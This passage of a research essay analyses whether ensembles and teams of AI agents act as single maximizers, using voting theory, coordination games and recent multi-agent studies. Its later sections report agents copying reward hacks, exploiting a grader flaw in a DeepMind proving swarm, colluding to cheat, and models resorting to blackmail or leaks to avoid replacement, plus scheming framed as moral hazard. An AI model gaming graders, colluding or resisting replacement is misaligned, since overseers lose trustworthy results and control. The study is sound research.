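A score of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were advanced in mid-2025 but are now old. The tasks covered science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. It was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, although both were about equally accurate. Model size had a less consistent effect. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell on easy questions as size increased, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones.

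Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a graduate-level science test and averaged the probabilities in ensembles of up to 32 answers. With $n$ answers in an ensemble, variance fell in proportion to $1/n$ and bias did not change, as the formula predicts for independent samples on a single question.

For example, suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.36, so its error-incoherence is 90%. Averaging nine samples cuts the variance to 0.04 and the error-incoherence to 50%. With 36 samples, the error-incoherence is 20%. The ensemble's errors are much smaller than the model's, but they increasingly look like those of an agent with a fixed wrong target.

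Averaging is also hard to apply to an agent's actions. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent often cannot return the world to its earlier state and try again, so its random errors accumulate.

### What error-incoherence leaves out

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that this measure has little to do with what people usually mean by incoherence. A model with tiny errors can score close to 1 if its bias is even smaller, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. In a reply, a member of the research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

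Error-incoherence alone doesn't show whether a group is a maximizer, because it compares repeated attempts at one task, while the weak axiom compares choices from different budgets. An agent that violated the weak axiom in exactly the same way every week would have an error-incoherence of 0, and a maximizer that occasionally slips at random could have a score of 1.

*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* gives a different possible explanation for the finding about longer reasoning. For many questions, a short argument may support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can support any of them. The questions would then make longer attempts vary more, whichever model was answering. This weakens the claim that long reasoning itself makes models erratic, but it does not affect the ensembling result, which follows from the arithmetic.

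In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They also note that their method needs a known target, such as a correct answer, so it provides little evidence about hidden or open-ended goals.

### Voting makes the commonest answer more common

A vote among samples from one model tends towards the model's most common answer. If the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and makes one particular mistake 45% of the time, a large enough ensemble will almost always make that mistake.

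Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 models in teams of up to 30 agents. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 agents was right on 54% of the problems. But going from two agents to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Most of the models had to answer before explaining their reasoning, so each model's answers varied little. Voting helped more with the two models that reasoned first, raising their accuracy across all the tasks by 7.2 and 2.8 points.

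Different models can share mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

The same arithmetic applies to goals. If a model would take a forbidden shortcut in 40% of samples, a majority vote of 101 independent samples would take it about 2% of the time, but at 60% the vote would take it about 98% of the time. Voting therefore makes the system more predictable in both cases, but safer only when the model would take the shortcut in less than half of samples.

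### How consistent voters produce a cycle

The previous section described three people whose majority votes form a cycle, although each person is consistent. An ensemble can have the same problem. Suppose it has to decide whether to patch a program, rewrite it or roll it back to an earlier version, and each sample from the model has one of these rankings, with equal probability:

- patch, rewrite, roll back
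- rewrite, roll back, patch
- roll back, patch, rewrite

The chance of a cycle then depends on the size of the ensemble.

| Number of samples | Chance that majority votes form a cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 9 | 57% |
| 31 | 92% |

The group's preferences form a cycle whenever no single ranking has a majority, which becomes more likely as the ensemble grows. Adding samples therefore makes the group less like a maximizer, even though each of the three votes becomes more predictable.

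The cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If an orchestrator compares two plans and then compares the winner with the third, the third plan wins. The orchestrator could therefore get any of the three by entering it last, without changing any votes.

David McGarvey proved in 1953 that majority votes between pairs of options can form any pattern. Adding two voters is enough to make A beat B. One ranks A first, B second and then the other options in some order. The other ranks those options in reverse order, followed by A and then B. The two voters agree that A is better than B and cancel out on every other pair. Repeating this for each pair produces the whole pattern. Like the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem for markets, this result shows what is possible but not how often it happens.

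Majority voting among an odd number of voters cannot produce cycles if the options lie on a line and each voter likes options less the further they are from the voter's favorite, on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median voter's favorite then beats every other option. This condition may hold when an ensemble votes on how much to spend, but it may not when the ensemble chooses among several unrelated plans.

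Another solution is to average scores instead of counting votes. If each sample gives every plan a number, the averages can always be put in a consistent order. This works only if the scores are comparable, because a sample that scores plans from 0 to 100 will outweigh one that scores them from 0 to 1. Rankings alone don't have this problem, but Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that they cannot provide a general solution either. With three or more options, if a rule always produces a consistent group ranking, follows unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only the samples' rankings of those two, then it must always follow one particular sample.

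### Contradictory verdicts on linked questions

Majorities can also contradict themselves about facts. Suppose three AI reviewers must decide whether to release a software update. They agree that they should release it only if it is both well tested and secure.

| | Well tested? | Secure? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
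| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's opinions are consistent, but by majority vote the reviewers accept both conditions for release and reject the release. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule, including majority voting, can treat all members alike and all questions alike and still turn every possible set of consistent opinions into a complete and consistent set of group opinions.

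The operator therefore has to put only some of the questions to a vote. If the reviewers vote only on testing and security, the update goes out although two of the three oppose it. If they vote only on the release, the team holds the update back, but no majority view explains why. In either case the team stops contradicting itself, but an observer who knows the individual opinions still cannot predict its decision without knowing which questions it votes on.

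### Why copies with one goal can still miss each other

Copies of one model can have exactly the same preferences, but Kirman and Koch showed that this does not guarantee that they behave like one maximizer when they have unequal budgets to spend on themselves. Even copies that care only about a shared result can achieve less than a single agent would.

In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner defined a team as a group whose members share one payoff but act separately and may have different information. The best joint plan for a team is always an equilibrium, meaning that no member can gain by changing its own part alone. Any such gain would raise the shared payoff, so the plan would not have been the best.

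However, worse plans can be equilibria too, as with the two agents in the previous section that both use an old file format. Radner showed in 1962 that, under some technical conditions, this cannot happen if the payoff is smooth and concave, meaning that the members' extra contributions have diminishing returns both individually and in combination. Concavity alone is not enough. Suppose two copies each write half of a report, and the report is only as good as its weaker half. If both halves have a quality of 3 out of 10, neither copy can improve the report by improving only its own half. The report's quality is concave, but the copies get stuck because it is not smooth where the two halves are equal.

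When several plans are equally good, the members also need to choose the same one. For example, two copies might be rewarded for naming the same city when they cannot communicate. Any city works if both name it, but if each picks one of $n$ cities at random, they match with probability $1/n$.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues tested this with 16 language models and a group of people. Each participant answered an open question, such as naming a city or a letter, without communicating with the others.

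| | Two copies of one model | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer when matching paid | 72% | 31% |
| Gave the same answer when differing paid | 27% | 3.5% |

Copies were much better than people at matching, but still failed in more than a quarter of attempts. They were much worse at differing, although there are many more ways to differ than to match. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, helped copies differ but made them worse at matching. Telling them that the other player was an identical copy hardly changed their performance.

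*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on multiple-choice matching tasks and found that more reasoning did not clearly help the models coordinate. One model often produced an elaborate argument and then picked the first option on the list. Because the researchers had shuffled the lists, two copies that both did this could end up with different answers.

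An operator can easily solve many of these problems by numbering the copies or giving them a shared list of tasks. The Fermat team's copies claimed tasks in a shared database, so they did not have to guess what the others were working on.

### A group can maximize expected utility when its members don't

*Agents which are EU-maximizing as a group are not EU-maximizing individually* addresses the reverse of the usual question, whether each member of a group that maximizes expected utility must also do so in its own choices. Its example is two traders who pool their returns and want to maximize the expected logarithm of their total wealth. They cannot coordinate, so both must follow the same rule.

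For example, suppose each trader has 100 credits and can either keep them or take a gamble that leaves it with 400 or 5, with equal probability. The two gambles are independent. The table shows, for each plan, the guaranteed total that the pair would consider equally good.

| Rule | Equivalent certain total |
|---|---|
| Both gamble | 190 |
| Both keep their credits | 200 |
| Each tosses its own coin to decide | 211 |
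| One keeps its credits and the other gambles | 229 |

Under the best plan, the traders take different roles, which identical copies cannot do without some way to tell themselves apart. The next best rule is to toss coins, because it gives them a chance of ending up in different roles.

A single expected-utility maximizer would never strictly prefer the coin toss to both options, because the toss's expected utility is the average of the options' utilities, which cannot be higher than both. Anyone who studied one trader's rule alone would therefore conclude that it violates the Independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that mixing two options with the same third possibility should not change which one the agent prefers.

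This conclusion assumes that choosing a rule chooses it for both traders. A trader that takes the other's rule as fixed faces an ordinary expected-utility problem. The best common rule here is to gamble about 42% of the time, and a trader that expects the other to follow it is indifferent between gambling and keeping its credits.

With many traders, the total becomes so predictable that each can maximize its own average return. The exception is a gamble that could leave a trader with nothing, because any finite number of traders could all lose everything, which is infinitely bad on a logarithmic scale.

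Developers often test a model's attitude to risk by questioning one copy at a time. The example of the traders shows why this could mislead developers about a deployment of many copies. A copy that behaves sensibly for the group may look reckless or inconsistent when tested alone, and copies that are each suitably cautious on their own may be too cautious together.

### Copies with different rewards

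An operator can also give copies of one model different instructions and combine their outputs. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) shows when this yields an output that no single query can produce.

In their examples, an output contains amounts $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ of three characteristics, and each copy can produce only a limited total. The designer can base rewards only on two cruder scores, $x_1+q\,x_3$ and $x_2+q\,x_3$, and must favor an output that is higher on both. This restriction represents the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants in a prompt. The model may also be unable to produce certain combinations of characteristics. The designer rewards one copy for the first score and the other for the second.

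| Mechanism | Value of $q$ and limit on the model | Outputs of the two copies | Combined output | Why one copy won't produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support expansion | 0.6, no limit | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | Average: (½, ½, 0) | It prefers (0, 0, 1), which scores 0.6 on both instead of 0.5 |
| Binding set contraction | 0.2, $x_1+x_2\le x_3$ | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | Overlap: (0, 0, 1) | It prefers (¼, ¼, ½), which scores 0.35 on both instead of 0.2 |
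| Feasibility expansion | 2, $x_3\le x_1+x_2$ | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | Overlap: (0, 0, 1) | It can't produce $x_3$ alone |

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan proved that combining outputs adds nothing unless it uses at least one of these mechanisms, however clumsy the prompts are. Feasibility expansion alone always makes some new output available. The other two guarantee this only in stronger forms, where the combined output differs enough from what the copies produced. If the model can produce any combination of characteristics, keeping only the overlap between outputs never adds anything, but summing them still can.

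They illustrated the mechanisms by asking GPT-4o-mini for lists of research papers. For support expansion, they allowed prompts to mention only "computer science theory" and "economics", and aimed for a list split between complexity theory and macroeconomics. Combining the lists from two prompts gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics, while the closest list from any single prompt had 74% complexity theory and no macroeconomics. The limit came from the restriction on prompts, since a single prompt that was allowed to name the two narrower topics produced an even split. They found similar effects with newer models, including GPT-5.4.

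Support expansion can also make a team look irrational to an observer who describes its goals too crudely. The pair that produces (½, ½, 0) passes up (0, 0, 1), which is better on both scores, so no maximizer of those scores would make that choice. But a utility function that depends on all three characteristics can rank the pair's output highest, and the designer presumably has such a function in mind. The pair then acts as one maximizer of the designer's goal, although each copy is maximizing something else.

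### When the orchestrator is the only one with wants

*A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (Garnier, 2026) models an orchestrated team as an economy. Each sub-agent is a firm that maximizes profit at given prices, and the orchestrator is the only consumer. The orchestrator routes work among the agents to maximize a welfare function that covers quality, speed and cost. Garnier proves that prices exist at which the orchestrator's demands match what the agents supply, and that this equilibrium is efficient. It is unique if adjustments to prices and routes shrink at every step.

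This model assumes a single maximizer, so it cannot show that a team becomes one. The orchestrator has a welfare function from the start, and nobody else consumes anything.

It does help to explain why orchestrated teams might avoid the problems of markets. Inconsistent totals arose earlier because price changes moved purchasing power between agents with different wants. Firms have no budgets to spend on themselves, so price changes cause no such income effects. If firm $i$ produces $y_i$, the group's total profit is

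$$p\cdot\sum_i y_i=\sum_i p\cdot y_i,$$

which is highest exactly when each firm's own profit is highest. Firms that take prices as given therefore always add up to one profit-maximizing firm, however different they are. A team of sub-agents would inherit this property if they had no wants beyond their assigned tasks. Garnier leaves open what happens when agents have objectives of their own or the orchestrator cannot observe their work accurately.

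### Sub-agents as employees

In what economists call a principal-agent problem, one party, the principal, delegates work to an agent that knows more than the principal does and may want something else. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that orchestrators will face both difficulties.

A sub-agent usually has information that its orchestrator lacks, because it has read files and used tools that the orchestrator has not. Its reasoning may also be hidden. The orchestrator could read everything, but its context is limited, and checking all the work would defeat the purpose of delegating it. Rauba and colleagues cite, as evidence that goals can conflict, simulated tests in which models sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

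Economists distinguish two forms of the problem. In *moral hazard*, the agent hides what it does, as an employee might hide a lack of effort. In *adverse selection*, it hides what kind of agent it is, as the seller of a faulty car does. Rauba and colleagues apply both terms to scheming, the secret pursuit of goals that the principal does not share. Moral hazard covers a sub-agent that sabotages its current task, and adverse selection covers one that behaves well until it has earned trust and wider permissions.

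A standard remedy for moral hazard is to pay for results. Suppose careful work raises the chance of success from one third to two thirds but costs the agent $c$. A fixed wage gives it no reason to be careful. A bonus $w$ for success does if

$$\tfrac23 w-c\ge\tfrac13 w,\qquad\text{or}\qquad w\ge 3c.$$

Rauba and colleagues give the example of a gold mine with these chances, where a $100 bonus for finding gold raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

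Rauba and colleagues also answer three objections, one of which is that language models may not be rational enough for economic theory to apply. They reply that rationality is a useful simplification even for people, and that it fits AI agents better than people because developers train agents to optimize objectives. But training a model on an objective does not guarantee that the model pursues it, and the "Hot Mess" study found that many failures were not consistent from one attempt to the next. Incentives can discourage a sub-agent from hiding its mistakes, but they won't prevent random mistakes.

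Rauba and colleagues argue that better technology will not let orchestrators see everything their sub-agents do, because some of a model's computation is hard to interpret even with full access, and monitoring will still take resources. This is the more convincing view, at least for large teams. But hidden information alone does not create a principal-agent problem. If sub-agents share the orchestrator's goal, they have a team problem in Marschak and Radner's sense, which calls for better communication rather than better incentives.

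The remaining objection is that incentives designed for people may not work on AI agents. Rauba and colleagues reply that a principal can either restrict what agents can do or reward them for doing what it wants. Restrictions work whatever the agent's goals are, but rewards require something that the agent values and the orchestrator controls. It is unclear what that would be for a sub-agent that exists for a single task. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that a contract with a language model is not well defined.

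Unlike most employers, an orchestrator can also give the same task to several copies of an agent and compare their reports. This can catch random errors and some individual misbehavior. But if the copies share a reason to hide something, their reports are correlated, and ten matching reports may be little better evidence than one.

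## How interacting AI agents come to a common choice or goal

Agents that exchange messages or read one another's work can change each other's choices, unlike the members of an ensemble. A group of them may agree on something that no member set out to choose.

### A game in which any word will do

In the naming game, players have to settle on a common word when any word would do. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies this game in groups of identical language models. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, such as "short" or "tall". Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Its instructions are to maximize its own points, and they do not mention a wider group.

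The four models were Phi-4, GPT-4o, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1, all of which are now old. Flint and colleagues first recorded how likely each model was to pick each word given every possible memory. A meeting has four possible outcomes and a memory covers up to five meetings, so there are only $1+4+16+64+256+1024=1365$ memories. They then used a table of these probabilities to simulate groups of up to a million agents without querying a model at every step, as Quadir reports in a summary for City St George's, University of London.

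An agent's individual bias is its preference between two words when its memory is empty. Flint and colleagues compared this bias with the words that groups of 24 agents settled on. Interaction amplified an existing bias for some pairs of words and created one for others. For example, GPT-4o agents started out neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups usually settled on "African". Interaction could also reverse a bias, so that the group settled on the word its members had at first disfavored.

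Agents of all four models had almost no preference between "her" and "his" at the start, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o groups chose "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. Above some threshold size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold ranged from 2 agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

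### How a group reverses its members' preference

Llama agents with empty memories prefer "straight" to "gay", but in groups of six or more, "gay" is the more likely outcome. Smaller groups show no sign of this reversal.

The reversal can happen because an agent's individual bias is its response to the empty memory, one of the 1,365 possible memories. An agent's memory is empty only in its first meeting. After that, the group's course depends on how agents respond to the other 1,364.

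A simplified example shows how this can produce a reversal in large groups only. Suppose agents choose between A and B in rounds, and in the first round each picks A with a probability of 70%. In later rounds, each agent hears the latest choices of two others. If the two agree, the agent copies them. If they differ, it picks B 60% of the time. In a large group where a share $x$ of the agents chose A, the share in the next round is

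$$x' = x^2 + 2x(1-x)\times 0.4 = 0.8x+0.2x^2.$$

The share choosing A falls from 70% to 66%, 61%, 57%, 52% and 47%, and eventually to zero. The agents' strong preference for A affects only the first round, while their slight tilt towards B in mixed cases affects every later round.

In a group of three, there is a 34% chance that all three agents pick A at the start, and then they never change. Including the cases where they agree on A later, the group settles on its members' preference, A, 54% of the time, although a large group of the same agents always reverses that preference. Real Llama agents respond in more complicated ways, but Flint and colleagues likewise found that early chance events mostly decide the outcome in small groups, which settle on whichever word gets ahead first.

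### Why large groups become certain

To explain the certainty, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field model, which describes a group so large that chance averages out. Ten neutral agents will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly on their first choices about a third of the time. Ten thousand will almost never be more than two percentage points away from an even split. If $x_k$ is the share of agents with memory $k$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent with memory $i$ has memory $k$ after meeting one with memory $j$, then

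$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=-x_k+\sum_{i,j}x_i\,x_j\,P_k(i,j).$$

The first term counts agents that lose memory $k$ when they meet someone, and the second counts agents that acquire it.

In nearly all cases, the shares can stop changing only when everyone remembers only the first word or everyone remembers only the second. Such an agreement is stable if the group would win over a few dissenters, and unstable if the dissenters would multiply. In the simplified example, agreement on A is unstable because a 1% share of dissenters would grow to 1.2% in the next round. For most combinations of model and words, agreement on the favored word is stable. Agreement on the other word is either unstable, or stable but impossible for a large group to reach if it starts with empty memories.

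Both words earn the same points, so a group that maximized its total score would reach agreement but have no preference for either word. The group's tendency to settle on the favored word could be described as an additional preference for it, unless both agreements are stable. In that case, a large group that began with the other word would stay with it, so the preference would depend on the starting point and would not be a consistent ranking of the two words.

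These groups' behavior is better described as settling than as maximizing. Some groups even miss out on the available points, such as the large Llama groups that never agreed on whether to use "old" or "young", or "less" or "more". If agents use each word half the time, they average 25 points per meeting instead of the 100 they could get by agreeing, although each is trying to maximize its own points.

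Critics of an earlier naming-game study suspected that models just reproduce what their training data contains about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that repeating a word after a success is a natural inference from the prompt, regardless of the model's training data. It adds that groups develop biases even when their members show none when tested alone, and that these biases differ between models. Familiarity with the game could explain why agents try to match each other, but it doesn't easily explain why Qwen groups end up with "her" and Llama groups with "his". Training data presumably still shaped the responses that lead to these outcomes.

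### Following the majority

Agents in the naming game see only their partners' choices. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, let them see everyone's. In this study, which *Science Advances* published in 2026, agents choose between two meaningless labels. One agent at a time reads a list of all the others' current choices and then chooses again. Write $m$ for the share of agents with the first label minus the share with the second. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first label closely followed

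$$P(m)=\tfrac12\bigl[1+\tanh(\beta m)\bigr].$$

De Marzo and colleagues call $\beta$ the majority force. An agent with $\beta=0$ chooses at random, and one with a very large $\beta$ always joins the majority. The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet align.

A majority can grow only if $\beta$ is above 1. Suppose 60% of the agents have the first label. With $\beta=1.5$, the next agent has a 65% chance of picking that label, so the majority tends to grow. With $\beta=0.5$, the chance is only 55%, so the majority tends to shrink. Full agreement requires a larger $\beta$, about $\tfrac12\ln N$ in a group of $N$ agents, because otherwise a few agents keep picking the other label.

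For most models, the majority force weakened as groups grew, so each had a critical size beyond which agreement became practically unreachable. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the level required for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. These are all old models, and the critical size rose steeply with capability, so it may be much higher for current models.

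*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception. Models recognized a 75% majority at every group size, but got worse at detecting narrow majorities as the list grew longer.

This helps reconcile the study with the naming game, in which larger groups more reliably chose a particular word. Agents in the naming game never read a long list, so extra agents only average out chance. Whether adding agents makes agreement more or less likely therefore depends on what each agent can see.

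### Groups that stay where they are put

The labels in that study had no meaning, so there was nothing for a group to get right or wrong. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions, on many of which the models lean one way. The formula needed only one more number, the bias $h$:

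$$P(m)=\tfrac12\bigl\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\bigr\}.$$

In one test, 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". They always moved towards the first when they started evenly split. When 70% started with the second, some runs ended with one opinion and some with the other. When 90% did, nearly all runs stayed with it. However, when the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the group moved to renewable energy from every starting point.

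The formula accounts for both patterns. Take $\beta=2$ and $h=0.2$, so that an agent facing an even split picks the first option 69% of the time. In a large group, $m$ stops changing when

$$m=\tanh[2(m+0.2)].$$

This has two stable solutions, one with 99% of the agents choosing the first option and another with 6% choosing it. If more than about 28.5% of the agents start with the first option, the group ends at 99%, and if fewer do, it ends at 6%. A larger bias or a weaker majority force would remove the lower solution, and the group would then move to the first option wherever it started.

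In a sense, such a group does maximize something. Its average movement always raises the function

$$F(m)=\frac1\beta\ln\cosh[\beta(m+h)]-\frac{m^2}{2},$$

whose slope is $\tanh[\beta(m+h)]-m$. In the example, $F$ is 0.36 at the upper solution, −0.02 at the lower one and −0.04 at the dividing line. A coherent maximizer of $F$ would go to the upper solution from anywhere. The group climbs to the nearest peak and stays there, unless a rare run of chance events carries it across the dip. Nor does the existence of $F$ show that the group has a goal. One can construct such a function whenever a single number describes the group and changes smoothly according to a fixed rule.

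De Marzo and colleagues also showed that a group's history can decide its choice. To a group of 50 agents that had settled on the first opinion on gender, they added 35 stubborn agents that always supported the second. The group switched to the second opinion and kept it after the stubborn agents left. In the energy example, however, the group returned to its original opinion even after the researchers added and then removed 225 stubborn agents.

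Someone who modeled the gender group as a single maximizer would have expected it to return too, since its members and options had not changed. Like the pizza committee, the group tends to keep what it has. But the committee was stuck because its members disagreed, while these agents all lean the same way and are stuck on the option they lean against.

The researchers estimate that more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap a Gemma group in this way, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. These agents could not give reasons or remember earlier rounds, so a group that can argue might escape more easily.

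### When more evidence divides a group

In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) gave each agent a small piece of a hidden national flag and let random pairs of agents exchange guesses about the country. In groups of GPT-4o agents, the average share of correct final answers was highest with 16 agents. Smaller groups were more likely to agree on a wrong country, while larger ones were more likely to split between the right country and a plausible rival. In one trial with the French flag, a group of 4 lacked decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru.

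Pavlova and Tanaka explain this with a model in which some agents are sure of what they saw and never change their minds, while the rest copy what they hear. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of getting a piece that convinces it of the right country and a 2% chance of getting one that convinces it of the rival. The table shows how likely a group is to contain each kind of convinced agent.

| Agents in the group | Neither kind | Only for the right country | Only for the rival | Both kinds |
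|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 32% | 6% | 2% |
| 16 | 13% | 59% | 6% | 22% |
| 64 | under 0.1% | 27% | 0.1% | 72% |

If a group has neither kind of agent, it drifts to some answer by chance. If it has only the first kind, the right answer can spread to everyone. If it has both, each camp keeps winning over undecided agents, and neither can eliminate the other. This explains the splits but only part of the drop in accuracy. If undecided agents copied both answers equally readily, the average share of correct answers would keep rising with group size. To reproduce the peak, the researchers also had to assume that undecided agents adopt one answer more readily than the other.

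The agents in the Flag Game all have the same goal, so large groups fail because of how they combine evidence. A single agent with all 64 pieces would know more than one with 16. Anthropic found a similar gap in groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. Each agent held some facts that the others lacked. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of the company's Mythos 5 model chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%.

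A split group is hard to describe as one agent, because no single set of beliefs explains what its members do. But Pavlova and Tanaka consider a split less dangerous than agreement on a false answer, since some members still have the right answer and could correct the others.

### How cheating spreads through a team

Agents that work together can copy methods as well as opinions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how agents pick up reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade any code that got around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

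Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier code, with a label showing whether the grader had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The problems themselves could account for part of this difference, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat may also tempt its teammates. Vaid avoided this by planting different records for agents with the same problems. When the record contained no cheat, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, and 96% did when it contained a single accepted cheat. For the older GPT-4.1, the share rose from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

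These agents had no cheat to copy, yet the starting figure was 44%. This seems to come from one sentence in their instructions, which said that the grader accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, agents that worked alone with this sentence also cheated in 44% of cases (30 of 68).

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings prevented cheating better than rejections did, especially when they came early. After an honest teammate had posted a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record showed as accepted.

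Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the other problem used in these networks, no agent copied the planted cheater, so whether cheating spreads also depends on the task.

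### What carried over to new tasks

If agents had acquired a goal of passing tests by any means, they should also cheat on later problems. Vaid tested this by giving agents a second problem and an empty record. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The effect therefore depended mostly on what was still in the agent's context.

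Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, or they may simply learn from it a method that works. Both seem to play a part. Agents copied a cheat less often after reading that an audit had reversed its acceptance, which suggests that permission matters, but most still copied it. Most of the effect also remained when there was no teammate to follow. Agents copied an accepted cheat in 84 of 84 cases when the record attributed it to a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt.

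Different models can influence one another too. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that agents based on small open-weight models could induce reward hacking in stronger closed-weight ones. It also showed that reward hacking can persist when a system pools candidate solutions from several agents, and can lead the system to assign more tasks to the agents that cheat.

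### One hundred provers with different aims

A swarm's results can make it look united even if its members are working against one another. In September 2026, Google DeepMind described a run in which 100 agents, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean. The agents had different personas but the same rule against cheating, and they shared a library of accepted proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the swarm proved 37 conjectures in about an hour. One agent then found a flaw in the grader, and the method for exploiting it spread through the library. About half an hour later, the grader had accepted submissions for all 34 remaining conjectures.

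| Members of the swarm | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Audited the library, warned others or complained to the organizers |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | Kept working on honest proofs |

An observer would have needed at least two goals to predict what each agent in the swarm would do. The goal of getting as many submissions accepted as possible is consistent with the scoreboard, but it doesn't explain why some whistleblowers demanded that the organizers take credit away from the cheaters, which would have lowered the swarm's score. The goal of producing only honest proofs doesn't explain the cheating.

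The run is an imperfect test of whether copies of one model share a goal. Each problem went to whichever agent submitted first, so the agents were competing as well as working together. The evidence against a single goal also comes only from the 38% of agents that knew about the cheating, more of which resisted than joined in. The other 62% never noticed it and might have taken either side.

By contrast, Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI evaluation agents helped one another cheat and about 700 joined a shared offshoot of that effort, though for different reasons.

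### Influence or a common situation

When many agents start doing the same thing, they may have acquired a shared goal by influencing one another, or they may be similar agents responding alike to the same situation. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson similarly notes that misaligned behavior can spread from agent to agent or arise in many agents at once when something in their shared environment triggers it. Anderson adds that a badly behaved swarm can be described either as a group whose members have each been changed by contact with the others or as a single agent that is less aligned than its members.

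Similar agents can act surprisingly alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. In a pricing game, agents that were each trying to maximize their own profit matched one another's prices to the penny. They could not send messages, but they could see each other's public prices, so they did not set prices independently. They still reached a common price without needing a common goal. Copies of an agent can also fail together because their errors are correlated.

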